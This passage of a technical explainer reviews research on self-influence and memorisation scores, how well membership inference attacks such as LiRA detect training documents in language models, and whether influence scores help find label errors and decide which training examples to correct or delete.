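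Feldman and Zhang found 38 examples with memorisation scores above 0.25 when they retrained only the last layer on subsets of CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned to place memorised images close to others of their class. A last-layer score may still rank examples usefully while greatly underestimating their effects, so it is better suited to a first check of which records to protect than to estimating the generalisation gap.

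Most single documents in a large language model's training data are hard to identify as members. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When models were trained for one pass over a typical amount of data, the LiRA attack ranked a member above a non-member less than 70% of the time at every model size. For a model with 44 million weights, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised this figure from 62% to 74%. Attack success did not correlate with whether training text could be extracted from the model, which fits the finding by Meeus and colleagues on near-duplicates.

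At a 1% false-positive rate, Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of documents inserted once, even with the ideal comparison model, but about 79% of papers inserted eight times. Evidence also adds up across documents, and thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A small average self-influence therefore gives little protection to someone who contributed many documents.

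### Finding label errors and deciding what to delete

Self-influence is a good way to choose which labels a person should check. Koh and Liang's experiment with spam emails suggested this. *f-INE* reports a similar test on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels changed. Its self-influence scores found wrong labels about as well as TracIn and better than endpoint influence functions. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared self-influence with three scores based on effects on validation examples. Self-influence was best at finding randomly changed labels, and it worked well when more than 10% of labels were wrong.

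None of the four scores reliably found anomalies, including examples of a class that the researchers had made rare. Self-influence can point to rare cases, as Feldman and Zhang's images show, but a low score does not prove that a case is common. The comparison estimated influence with TracIn on the last layer only, which may have contributed to the failure. Scores that add up an example's effects on validation examples can also miss its influence if it helps some and harms others.

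Effects on a single query avoid this cancellation. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looked for the training examples that most harmed the prediction for a misclassified test image. All ten of the most harmful examples had changed labels when the image was a handwritten digit, but only three of ten did when it was a chest X-ray. Since 20% of the labels had been changed, ten examples chosen at random would include at least three changed labels about a third of the time, so the X-ray result is weak evidence.

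Deleting every example with a high score would remove useful rare cases along with errors. If a label is wrong, correcting it is usually better than deleting the example. Deletion does not reliably solve the privacy problem either. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that removing the most exposed records often exposes others, an effect known as the privacy onion. One possible reason is that deleting all but one of a group of near-duplicates makes the last one unique, which probably raises its self-influence.

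In the bird example, deleting the photograph lowers the expected population risk only if its label is more likely to be wrong than right, and a self-influence of 1 is consistent with either case. Held-out data could in principle settle the question, but only one photograph in 20,000 shows the rare species, so a test set of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Asking someone who knows birds to check the label is often more practical.
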